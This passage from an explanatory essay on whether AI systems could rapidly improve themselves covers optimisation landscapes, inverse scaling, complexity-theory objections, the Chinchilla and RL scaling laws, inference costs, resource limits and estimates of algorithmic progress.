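Real directions are not independent like coin tosses, but physicists have found a similar pattern in random smooth functions. The higher a level point is, the more directions lead down from it, so nearly all the true minima are close in height to the lowest one. Dauphin and colleagues found the same relationship in small networks trained on shrunken images. Saddle points can still slow training so much that it seems to have stopped, because the ground around them is nearly flat. *Are Saddles Good Enough for Deep Learning?* (2017) argues that deep networks finish training at saddle points, and that these are often good enough.

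The NK model with K = N − 1 also has many dimensions, but it is full of local optima. Neural networks differ because their loss is smooth. A tiny change to the weights changes the loss only slightly, so the slope at one point is a good guide to the loss nearby. The fully random NK model has no slope to follow. The theory for random functions and the tests on small networks don't prove that very large networks are free of bad minima, but the success of large-scale training is strong evidence that such minima are rarely a serious obstacle.

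Gradient descent also differs from strict hill-climbing in that it sometimes makes things worse for a while. Suppose that in one direction the loss is shaped like a bowl, with height ax²/2, where x is the distance from the bottom and a measures how tightly the bowl curves. A step of size η takes the search from x to (1 − ηa)x. If η is 0.1, the results are:

| Curvature a | Position after one step | Result |
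|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5x | Moves closer to the bottom |
| 15 | −0.5x | Overshoots, but ends up closer |
| 25 | −1.5x | Overshoots and ends up further away |

The dividing line is a curvature of 2/η, which is 20 here. In a perfect bowl with higher curvature, every step increases the loss. Neural networks behave differently. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found that the sharpest curvature rose during training until it reached about 2/η and then stayed near that level. The loss occasionally jumped but kept falling over longer periods.

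*Edge Flow* (Marion, 2026) models how the jumps correct themselves. When the curvature is above the limit, the weights bounce from side to side in growing swings. The swings push the weights towards a less sharply curved region, where the bouncing dies down. Smaller steps can prevent this, but training then needs more of them. In one of Cohen and colleagues' experiments, training took 3,700 steps at a size small enough to avoid the jumps and 1,000 at a larger size.

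Cohen and colleagues used all the training data at every step, whereas developers normally use small random batches, which produce a less regular pattern. The rises in loss are also brief. These rises are a reason not to reject every change that lowers a score, but it is much harder to get from one design to another when that means going through a long series of worse designs.

### Choosing the network's design

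Gradient descent finds good weights for a network whose layout, data and training method are already in place. The evidence from training is much less reassuring about the outer search, which has to choose those three things. A change of layout is often all or nothing, so it can't be made in tiny steps as a change to a weight can, and calculus usually gives no direction towards a better layout. Testing a new design can mean training a whole new model, which takes far more compute than a single training step. The parts also interact, since a change to the network may help only with a new step size or different data. The landscape of the outer search therefore looks more like an NK landscape with K above 0, though there is far less direct evidence about how rugged it is.

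Researchers have a large advantage over the hill-climber in the NK model because they can change several things at once. The change from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to transformers, the kind behind today's language models, replaced several interacting parts together. But the number of combinations grows quickly. With 30 yes-or-no choices, there are 30 single changes, 435 pairs and 4,060 sets of three. Nobody can afford to train a full-sized model for each, so researchers try ideas on small models and use judgement to pick promising combinations. To speed up this search, AI systems need either many reliable tests that take little compute or good judgement of their own.

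### When more size or thinking makes results worse

A simpler option than looking for a new design is to make the network larger, train it for longer or let it reason for longer before it answers. This usually helps, but the improvement isn't always steady.

One exception is double descent. As a network grows, its error on new examples first falls, then rises around the size where it is just large enough to fit all its training examples, and then falls again. A likely reason is that a network of that size has very few ways to fit all the examples, including any with wrong labels, and most of them are contorted. A much larger network has many ways to fit them, and training tends to find a smoother one. Error can also rise and fall again in this way as training gets longer. A researcher who tried only sizes up to the peak in error would wrongly conclude that larger networks are worse.

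On some tasks, larger language models do worse than smaller ones, which is called inverse scaling. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find such tasks, produced 11. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one of them, hindsight neglect. Suppose someone takes a bet with a 90 percent chance of winning $100 and a 10 percent chance of losing $50, and loses. The bet was worth taking, because its expected value was $85. The model has to judge whether such a bet was worth taking after seeing several solved examples in which the good bets happened to win and the bad ones happened to lose. The smaller models did about as well as guessing. Models trained with more than about 10^22 calculations did worse than guessing, as they would if they had learned from the examples that a bet is good when it wins.

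Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, summarise follow-up work in which performance on many of these tasks rose again with larger models, forming a U shape. They also looked for inverse scaling in more recent models that handle both images and text. They gave 19 of these models, from four families, the same 29,386 questions and compared every smaller model with every larger one in its family on each type of question. They counted a case of inverse scaling when at least 20 questions were available and the smaller model was ahead by at least five.

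This happened in 375 of 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6 percent. On jigsaw puzzles, a model with 4 billion weights beat one with 32 billion from the same family by 22 percentage points. Only 133 of the 375 cases would pass the usual significance test, and Saxena and colleagues warn that even this test is too lenient, because they picked the cases out of thousands of comparisons. However, 13 question types showed the effect in at least three of the four families, which is harder to explain by chance. Models in the same family can also differ in their training data, so size may not be the cause. In most cases accuracy rose and fell as models got larger, instead of falling steadily, and the largest model in each family was usually best or nearly best overall. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports inverse scaling on 7.7 percent of benchmark problems.

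At least one such pattern was still present in frontier models in 2026. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) reports that more capable models make better forecasts under a common rule for scoring yes-or-no predictions, but that the same outputs score worse under a rule that covers a whole range of possible values. Researchers who used only the first rule would see steady progress. The more capable models do worse under the second rule apparently because they commit too strongly to their forecasts.

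Extra inference compute, the calculations a model uses when it runs, can also make its answers less accurate. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models simple questions, such as how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, and added irrelevant statements about probability. When the researchers asked for longer reasoning, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100 percent to between 85 and 90 percent. When they let DeepSeek R1 determine the length, its accuracy on questions with five distractions was 70 percent in its shortest attempts and 30 percent in its longest. DeepSeek R1 didn't show that decline when the researchers set the length, so confusion may have caused some of its long answers rather than resulted from them.

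Gema and colleagues found these declines only on tasks designed to reveal them, and standard arithmetic tests showed none. The models date from 2025, so the figures may not apply to current ones. Changes in training can remove the problem. In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), an untrained audio model's accuracy collapsed when it reasoned for longer. After training that rewarded good reasoning and penalised needless length, accuracy peaked at 77.1 percent, with reasoning only about 35 to 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) long.

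Scale still helps in general, but these exceptions make it harder to decide which changes to keep. An improvement loop that uses only an average score will miss the abilities that got worse, and the loss will carry forward if the next round of research depends on one of them. But rejecting every change that makes any ability worse will discard models that are better overall.

### No free lunch and hard problems

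Some objections to self-improvement are mathematical. The no-free-lunch theorem, which Chollet cited, also has a version for search. Averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to designs, all search methods that never check the same design twice perform equally well, so a method that always moves to the worst neighbour does as well as hill-climbing.

For example, if three designs, A, B and C, each score either 0 or 1, there are eight possible sets of scores. A scores 1 in four of them, and among those four, B and C each score 1 in two. So knowing A's score doesn't help a search decide whether to try B or C next.

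This rules out a program that becomes better at searching every possible landscape. Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet applies here too, because the scores of AI designs have patterns. For example, a training method that works on one model often works on a similar one. A more modest worry remains that a search method tuned to improving today's designs may be bad at finding whatever replaces them.

Another objection comes from computational complexity, the study of how much work problems require. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem without the work growing explosively as the problem gets bigger, and most computer scientists believe none exists. One such problem is finding the shortest route through a set of cities, known as the travelling salesman problem. A commenter on the sceptical essay *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* pointed out that designing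 circuits and managing a computer's memory involve problems of this kind, so a system trying to improve its own hardware and software might soon run into diminishing returns.

The NK model has the same difficulty. *An Analysis of Phase Transition in NK Landscapes* (2011) notes that when each part depends on two or more others, deciding whether any design reaches the highest possible score is NP-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. Each extra part doubles the number of possible designs, so checking them all soon becomes impractical. Twenty parts give about a million, and 60 give about a billion billion.

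The commenter who raised the objection also gave some of the replies to it. These results concern the hardest cases, and those that come up in practice may be easier or have regular features that a program can exploit. The required work may also be manageable at the sizes that matter. Most importantly, an improving system only has to find a better design than the one it has, not the best one, just as a delivery company can save money with a route 2 percent longer than the shortest.

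That last reply also poses a problem for believers in an intelligence explosion. If existing methods already come within 2 percent of the shortest route, unlimited intelligence could shorten their routes by only about 2 percent more. Complexity theory gives no general reason to expect self-improvement to stop early, but the room left for improvement depends on how far today's AI designs are from the best possible ones, which the theory doesn't measure.

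### What evolution's success implies

Evolution is a local search that produced general intelligence. Mutations make mostly small changes, and natural selection tends to keep the ones that help an organism survive and reproduce, regardless of what later changes they might make possible. So at least one series of workable steps leads from simple organisms to the human brain, and some lineage got past any local optima along the way.

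Many people conclude that engineers should be able to do what evolution did, but faster. *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* partly agrees, listing several advantages that intelligence has over evolution, including the ability to plan, to jump across gaps that evolution would have to cross in small steps, and to copy solutions from others. But it argues that intelligence and evolution both depend on luck to find anything really new, and that a dramatic increase in intelligence would require something really new.

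The essay's example is flight, where aircraft still can't match the manoeuvrability or energy efficiency of birds and insects. Commenters objected that the comparison is unfair because small flyers are stronger for their weight than large ones, for reasons unrelated to good design. The essay also asked why no program had taught itself chess from the rules alone, but programs have since done so.

The claim about luck is partly right, since nobody can fully plan a discovery, but the odds of success matter just as much. If a researcher's guesses succeed one time in a hundred and random mutations one time in a billion, both rely on chance, but the researcher is ten million times more likely to succeed on each attempt. The essay contains no estimate of this ratio for improvements to intelligence.

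Evolution's success is also poor evidence that the search was easy. The search took billions of years and an enormous number of organisms, and most lineages never came close to human intelligence. Any species that can ask how likely its own evolution was must belong to a lineage that succeeded, however low the odds were.

Evolution was not strict hill-climbing either. Many mutations have no effect on fitness, so a population can drift among equally fit variants until it reaches one from which improvement is possible. Some biologists, including Stephen Jay Gould and Michael Lynch, think that natural selection was not the main cause of the growth in complexity, and that strong selection can even prevent it by removing the intermediate forms. Lehman and Stanley review this view and describe it as growing but controversial. If it is correct, evolution produced intelligence partly because it kept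 changes that a hill-climber would have rejected.

Human intelligence is also only the level that evolution has reached so far. It doesn't show whether small changes could produce much greater intelligence, or whether today's AI systems, which are built very differently from brains, could improve through a similar series of steps.

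## What more computing power buys

Developers can get a better model by training an existing design with more compute. Since about 2020, they have been able to predict quite accurately how far this will reduce the loss. The cost of extra compute is also easier to estimate than the cost of looking for new ideas.

### The Chinchilla law

The best-known scaling law dates from 2022, when Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and fitted a formula to their losses. The law takes its name from Chinchilla, a larger model that they then trained according to their results:

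L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the loss.
- N is the number of weights.
- D is the number of tokens in the training text.
- E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and text, because nobody can predict every next word.
- A and a determine how much loss comes from having too few weights, and how quickly more weights reduce it.
- B and b do the same for having too little text.

More compute can reduce only the last two terms, so together they make up the reducible part of the loss. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, estimated that E is 1.8172, A is 482.01, a is 0.3478, B is 2,085.43 and b is 0.3658. With these values, halving the reducible part takes about 49 times as much compute:

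1. Halving A/N^a takes 2^(1/0.3478), or about 7.3, times as many weights.
2. Halving B/D^b takes 2^(1/0.3658), or about 6.7, times as much text.
3. Training takes roughly six calculations per weight per token, so compute grows by 7.3 × 6.7, or about 49 times.

Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and about 20 tokens of text for each. Here is what the law predicts for Chinchilla and for two larger models:

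| Compute | Weights | Tokens | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.157 | 1.974 |
| 49 | 514 billion | 9.3 trillion | 0.078 | 1.896 |
| 2,400 | 3.8 trillion | 62 trillion | 0.039 | 1.856 |

The first 49-fold increase lowers the total loss by only 4 percent, because most of the loss is E.

DeepMind's original constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu and colleagues found this by reading 240 results off the positions and colours of dots in a chart from the 2022 paper. The program that fitted the formula had stopped too early, as a lead author later confirmed, and rounding made the published numbers less accurate still. The corrected constants imply that a model like Chinchilla should be trained on about 20 tokens per weight, rather than the 70 or so implied by the original ones. This matches DeepMind's other two methods and the ratio used for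 Chinchilla itself. The corrected constants also imply that halving the reducible loss takes less extra compute than the original ones did, which put it at 88 times as much.

Researchers have also changed the formula. In the Chinchilla law, the effect of adding weights doesn't depend on the amount of training text. *Skaling* (2026) combines Chinchilla's exponents with a term that lets weights and text interact, as in an earlier law from OpenAI. On one large set of training runs, the new formula's errors were about a third as large as the Chinchilla law's when predicting models bigger than those used for the fit (0.47 against 1.48). For the most distant predictions, the errors were nearly the same (2.32 against 2.46). The revised formulas still show the basic pattern of smooth but shrinking gains.

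### Why small falls in loss can matter a lot or hardly at all

A 4 percent fall in loss has a large effect over a long text, because the loss is an average per token and small differences multiply. Going from 1.974 to 1.896 raises the probability that a model typically gives to the correct next token from about 14 percent to about 15 percent. This makes a 100-token passage about 2,500 times more probable.

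Something similar happens on long tasks. *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* summarises Ord's proposal that AI agents have a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. Suppose a better model cuts that chance from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. Its success rate on ten-minute tasks rises from 90 to 99 percent, which many users would barely notice. On eight-hour tasks it rises from under 1 percent to 62 percent, so the model goes from useless to fairly useful.

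Benchmarks add a further distortion. Under Epoch's equation, a model's score on a test changes fastest when the model's capability is close to the test's difficulty. Suppose a developer's models gain 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) four times in a row. Their expected scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles would be:

| ECI | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|
| 115 | 0.2% |
| 130 | 4% |
| 145 | 48% |
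| 160 | 96% |
| 175 | 99.8% |

Someone who watched only this test would see almost no progress, then two enormous jumps, then almost no progress again, even though the underlying gain was the same each time. A fall in loss can also have little practical value if it comes from better predicting things users don't care about, such as the phrasing of advertisements.

A developer can't predict from the loss alone which tasks a larger model will be able to do. According to Ord's essay *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before. Each was noticeably more capable, but nobody could have predicted its particular new abilities from the loss curve.

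### The slope of capability against compute

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a model's ECI score rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.72), which is about 4.5 points per doubling or 15 points per tenfold increase. They describe the relationship between the score and the logarithm of training compute as close to a straight line over many orders of magnitude.

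The compute needed for each further gain therefore grows very quickly. If a training run costs $100 million, then with the same methods and prices, a model 15 points better would cost $1 billion, one 30 points better $10 billion, and one 45 points better $100 billion. Closing the 24-point gap between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2 would have taken about 40 times as much compute if nothing else had improved.

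The slope may be too high, though. Newer models tend to use both more compute and better methods, so a comparison across all models can credit compute with gains that came from the methods. Comparing models from the same family largely avoids this. Meta trained the models in each of its Llama families on roughly the same amount of text, so their compute rises in step with their size. With the ECI scores that Epoch AI publishes, the comparison looks like this:

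| Models | Increase in compute | Change in ECI | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 to 70 billion weights | 10 times | 98.4 to 113.6 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 to 70 billion | 8.8 times | 115.4 to 125.5 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 to 405 billion | 5.8 times | 125.5 to 129.0 | 5 |

The first row matches Cunningham and colleagues' estimate and the last is far below it. This is only weak evidence of a declining slope, because the likely ranges for the last two scores overlap, and Meta used all the extra compute to increase model size rather than dividing it between model size and training text. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) also finds what it calls weak evidence of declining returns, using METR's time horizons instead of Epoch's index.

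Results from older-style models support the same conclusion. Training compute grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to 2024. At 6.5 points per factor of e, that growth should add 9 or 10 points a year. The best models without long reasoning gained only about 6 points a year, even with improved methods. Either developers increased compute more slowly for these models, or each increase added fewer points. The best models overall have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering.

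### Reinforcement learning

Those reasoning models depend on a second stage of training. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict text. In the second, reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts problems, a verifier checks its answers, and training makes it more likely to use the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers. Developers can put more compute into this stage as well.

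The largest published study of how RL scales used more than 400,000 hours of work by graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI training. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained models on mathematics problems and tested them on 1,000 problems held back from training. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of correct answers, R:

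R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

Here C is the RL compute, R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling, which the score approaches as compute increases but never passes. M is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B determines how steep the curve is. If B is 1, for example, a developer needs nine times M to get 90 percent of the possible gain and 99 times M to get 99 percent.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run, and its forecast closely matched the scores over the next 50,000. Their best recipe had a ceiling of 61 percent.

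That ceiling is specific to one training recipe, so it is weak evidence about the limits of RL in general. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 percent. Most other adjustments changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling. Some methods that were ahead with little compute fell behind with more, so a developer who compared methods only in small tests would have kept the wrong one.

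It can be hard to predict whether performance will level off. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model with 14 billion weights, one on mathematics and the other on mathematics and some programming. They fitted two curves to the results from the first 200 training steps, one that levels off and one that keeps rising by the same amount for each tenfold increase in compute. Both curves fitted almost perfectly. The researchers then continued training to step 350, using nearly twice the compute. The model trained only on mathematics kept improving, while the other began to level off. Forecasts were also less reliable for programming and planning tests than for mathematics.

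RL can reduce the range of problems a model can solve even while raising its usual score. On several mathematics tests, Cheng and colleagues' trained models were more likely than the originals to succeed on a single attempt, but solved fewer problems when given 1,024 attempts at each. Training had made successful approaches more common but some rare ones rarer. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the original model nearly always failed on a single attempt, RL raised the success rate from 3.8 to 9.9 percent with one attempt and from 34 to 51 percent with 1,024.

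Companies rarely publish such curves for their best models. *How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, October 2025) uses charts that OpenAI released for its o1 and o3 models. On AIME, a mathematics contest for strong high-school students, o1's score rose from about 33 to 66 percent with 100 times as much RL compute. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times as much. The o3 chart fits this estimate, since the score rose from about 26 to 88 percent as compute increased 10,000-fold.

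Early RL was a bargain despite these poor returns, because it started as a tiny part of training. The table shows why this couldn't last, taking pretraining compute as 1:

| RL compute | Total training compute | Cost increase from the last row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |

Each row has ten times as much RL as the one before and should bring a similar gain. Ord thought that xAI's Grok 4 had reached the third row by July 2025, and that other leading companies were probably not far behind. He expected cheap RL scaling to end after perhaps one more tenfold increase. *METR Time Horizons*, written in early 2026, likewise predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027 as RL took up a sizeable share of compute.

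By November 2026, neither Epoch's index nor METR's time horizons showed a clear slowdown. The evidence so far is therefore against the forecast of slower progress, but Ord's cost estimates could still be right, because better methods or longer reasoning may have kept progress from slowing. The companies don't disclose enough to tell how much each contributed. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* agrees with much of Ord's analysis but warns that there is little data on RL scaling.

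### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

A finished model can also use more compute each time it runs, by reasoning for longer or by trying a problem many times. Tripling this inference compute has raised scores about as much as a tenfold increase in RL compute. In OpenAI's chart for o1, 100 times as much inference compute raised the AIME score from roughly 20 to 80 percent. Ord found similar rates of improvement for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on AIME, and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI.

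Reinforcement learning (RL) trains models to make good use of long reasoning. In one of Ord's examples, a reasoning model could productively use about 30 times as much text as the model it came from, and this raised its score far more than RL did at a fixed length.

A company pays for training once and for inference every time someone uses the model. If a task costs 10 cents, using 100 times as much reasoning raises the cost to $10. Ord cites two estimates that matching a 100-fold increase in training compute takes about 1,000 times as much inference, or roughly 32 times as much for each tenfold increase in training. Cunningham and colleagues use figures that imply a range of about 9 to 90 times, but they warn that the underlying study is old. More reasoning makes sense for a few valuable problems, such as a research question, whereas a better-trained model is cheaper for work people repeat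 millions of times.

Longer reasoning also has limits. Some models' accuracy levels off below 80 percent, and Gema and colleagues' experiments showed that accuracy can even fall. Repeated attempts have limits too. Cheng and colleagues' original model solved 34 percent of BoxNet problems with 1,024 attempts at each. It would have solved practically all of them if it had the same 3.8 percent chance on every problem, so it had almost no chance on most. Multiple attempts are also useful only if something can pick out the correct one, which is easy for a program with tests and hard for a research plan.

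### Is intelligence hard to raise, or is the scale logarithmic?

Pretraining, RL and inference all follow roughly the same pattern, in which each equal gain requires multiplying the compute again. In *The Scaling Paradox*, Ord argues that these returns are extremely poor. Under OpenAI's 2020 scaling law, halving the total loss takes about a million times as much compute. In computer science, needing exponentially more resources for steady gains usually suggests a brute-force method. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for each level of performance, but according to Ord, they haven't made the compute needed rise any less steeply as performance improves.

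The million-fold figure makes progress look harder than it is, because it includes loss that no model can remove. That irreducible loss, E, makes up 92 percent of Chinchilla's total loss under the corrected law, so no amount of compute could halve the total. Halving the part that compute can reduce still takes 49 times as much compute.

Ord's reading also depends on the choice of scale, as it did with the chess ratings. On a formula in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 15 ECI points correspond to a time horizon about ten times as long. Cunningham and colleagues, for convenience in their equations, define capability as e raised to the power of the ECI score. The same two increases in compute then look like this:

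| Training compute | ECI | Time horizon | e^ECI, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 145 | 10 | 3 million |
| 100 | 160 | 100 | 10 trillion |

Returns to compute are shrinking in the second column, constant in the third and explosive in the fourth. The conversion to time horizons is approximate. Returns measured by benchmark scores would follow yet another pattern. *InfiX-V1* (2026), a paper on low-cost training, assumes that each extra point takes more compute as fewer errors remain. Under its formula, a one-point gain at 95 percent takes ten times as large a percentage increase in compute as a one-point gain at 50 percent.

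However, if a particular better model takes ten times the compute of the current one, the developer has to find that compute whatever scale is used to measure the improvement. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, argues that diminishing returns therefore place growing demands on developers, who can meet them only if chips, algorithms and systems keep becoming more efficient.

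Both sides can agree on this much, but they still disagree about what the better model is worth. Ord accepts that income could grow faster than these technical measures, and perhaps faster than costs. If a model that handles tasks ten times as long also earns ten times as much, its income can pay for a training run ten times as large. For self-improvement, the corresponding question is how much more research the better model can do. We can't infer that from logarithmic returns, but they do mean that each step requires a large increase in computing power.

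### Data, power and money

The supply of text is one limit on how far more computing power can reduce a model's loss. Halving Chinchilla's reducible loss a third time would take about 410 trillion tokens, while Llama 3.1 was trained on roughly 15 trillion. Cunningham and colleagues think that better filtering of existing text may be a one-time gain, but that developers can probably keep producing material for later stages of training, such as problems with checkable answers. They found hardly any public estimates of how much companies spend on data.

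Power and chips limit how fast compute can grow. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Local opposition in the United States led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and companies have cancelled $85 billion worth of projects in three years. Scaling up reinforcement learning enough to match the jump from one GPT generation to the next is out of reach, since Ord estimates that it would take a million times as much. Starting from Grok 4, that would require a million data centres the size of the 200,000-GPU one that trained it, and five years of the world's electricity.

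Spending has grown fastest of all. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in the whole of 2023 and almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of about $40 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Three more years of fourfold growth would take Anthropic's spending to about $2.6 trillion a year, so that pace probably can't last into the 2030s. Better hardware somewhat increases what each dollar buys. Worldwide capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, faster than the 2.6-fold growth in raw computing capacity, because running a model also depends on memory and on how quickly chips exchange data.

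If growth in training compute slows, the hardest goals are delayed the most. When compute grows fourfold a year, it alone adds 15 ECI points in about 20 months and 30 points in 40 months. At 1.5-fold growth, adding 15 points takes nearly six years and adding 30 takes more than eleven.

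## What better algorithms buy, and how hard they are to find

Better methods can make up for slower growth in compute, because they let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. Researchers measure this as algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. If a new method halves the compute a model needs, algorithmic efficiency doubles. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so either a training run ten times as large or a method ten times as efficient raises it tenfold. Despite the name, the usual estimates of algorithmic efficiency also count gains from better training data.

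### How researchers infer the gain

Companies rarely publish direct comparisons of their old and new methods, so researchers mostly work from the scores of released models. They credit better algorithms with whatever improvement the extra compute can't explain. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), one year's calculation might look like this:

1. The best score rises by 14 points in a year.
2. A tenfold increase in training compute is worth about 15 points, by Cunningham and colleagues' estimate.
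3. A gain of 14 points therefore takes 10^(14/15), or about 8.6, times as much effective compute.
4. If training compute grew fourfold, dividing 8.6 by 4 leaves a 2.1-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency.

Modest changes to the inputs produce very different answers:

| Growth in training compute | Efficiency gain if tenfold compute is worth 15 points | Efficiency gain if it is worth 10 points |
|---|---|---|
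| Fourfold | 2.1-fold | 6.3-fold |
| Twofold | 4.3-fold | 13-fold |
| None | 8.6-fold | 25-fold |

Ten points is plausible, since it is within the range for Meta's Llama 3.1 models. The growth in training compute is also uncertain, because little public data exists for models released since 2024.

Another approach is to pick a level of capability and track the least compute that any model has used to reach it. This avoids having to estimate how much compute improves capability, but few models are at any one level, and comparing just two can give an absurd result. In a 2026 review of the field, Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to a 244-million-fold gain in a year.

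### Estimates from threefold to sixtyfold

The standard estimate, from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of language models from 2012 to 2023, is that the pretraining compute needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold a year. In December 2025, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used ECI scores and compute estimates for more recent models to put the fall at about sixfold a year. That same month, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimated 16- to 60-fold by tracking the models that used the least compute to reach each level between 2023 and 2025. Epoch AI reviewed these estimates and gave its own best guess of tenfold.

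| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Mostly pretraining | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pretraining | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI | All training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

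The first three rows give 95 percent intervals and the last two give 80 percent intervals, so the last two ranges would be even wider at 95 percent.

Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. MIRI's figure measures catch-up progress, meaning how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. A commenter on the forum version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that the result depends heavily on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Many people believe that the developers of these models used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If so, the next model to match them looks like a huge advance, even if the most efficient developers have hardly improved.

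Epoch AI's tenfold guess is higher than the standard figure partly because it includes post-training, the reinforcement learning and other work that follows pretraining. One estimate in its review is that the training behind early reasoning models improved results on some science and mathematics tests about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have. Companies publish so little about post-training compute that nobody has a reliable trend for it.

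The estimates may also be too high. The statistical models usually assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which is false. Parker Whitfill, an economist at MIT, argued that correcting this could make progress as much as nine times slower in one of Epoch's estimates. Simple comparisons between pairs of models also give lower numbers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scored far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which implies a gain of two- to fivefold a year. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

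A gain of several-fold a year is well supported, but the difference between threefold and tenfold grows very large over time. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. Its methods would be roughly 700 times as efficient as GPT-2's at threefold a year, and a million times as efficient at tenfold. Yet both models are transformers that learned to predict text, and their designs don't look different enough to explain a million-fold gain.

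### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the missing gains by experiment. They replaced the modern components of a small transformer with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. These components included the rule for updating the weights and the method for encoding word order. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

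All the improvements together, including the change from LSTMs to transformers, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying their separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Including other people's estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and networks that use only some of their weights for each token raised the total to only about 76-fold. By comparison, Ho and colleagues' estimate of threefold a year compounds to about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

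Most of the gap disappeared when Gundlach and colleagues varied the amount of compute. They trained an LSTM, a transformer with older components, and a modern transformer, each at a range of sizes. As compute increased, the two transformers improved at almost the same rate, but the LSTM fell further behind. With both designs unchanged, the modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a fairly high loss and 29 times as efficient at a lower loss, which takes more compute to reach.

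An improvement like this is scale-dependent, because the gain from it grows with the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues extended the trends to 1.3 × 10^22 calculations, their figure for a notable model's training run in 2023:

| Change | Efficiency gain | Doublings | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold | 8.5 | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and training text | 3.7-fold | 1.9 | 16% |
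| All the other changes counted | 2.6-fold | 1.4 | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360-fold | 11.7 | 100% |

The rebalancing came with the Chinchilla law, when developers learned that their models were too large for the amount of text they used. It also depends on scale, so two scale-dependent changes make up 88 percent of the total.

The 352 figure relies on a long extrapolation, since the LSTM runs used fewer than 10^17 calculations and the trend has to hold over a further 100,000-fold increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues found that the two changes still made up most of the total when they varied the difference between the LSTM and transformer trends by 25 percent. But they acknowledge that better settings for large LSTMs might narrow the gap, and that hardly anyone has looked for them. Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000 is still 6.5 times their total. Better data could account for the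 rest, or many small improvements that nobody has tested.

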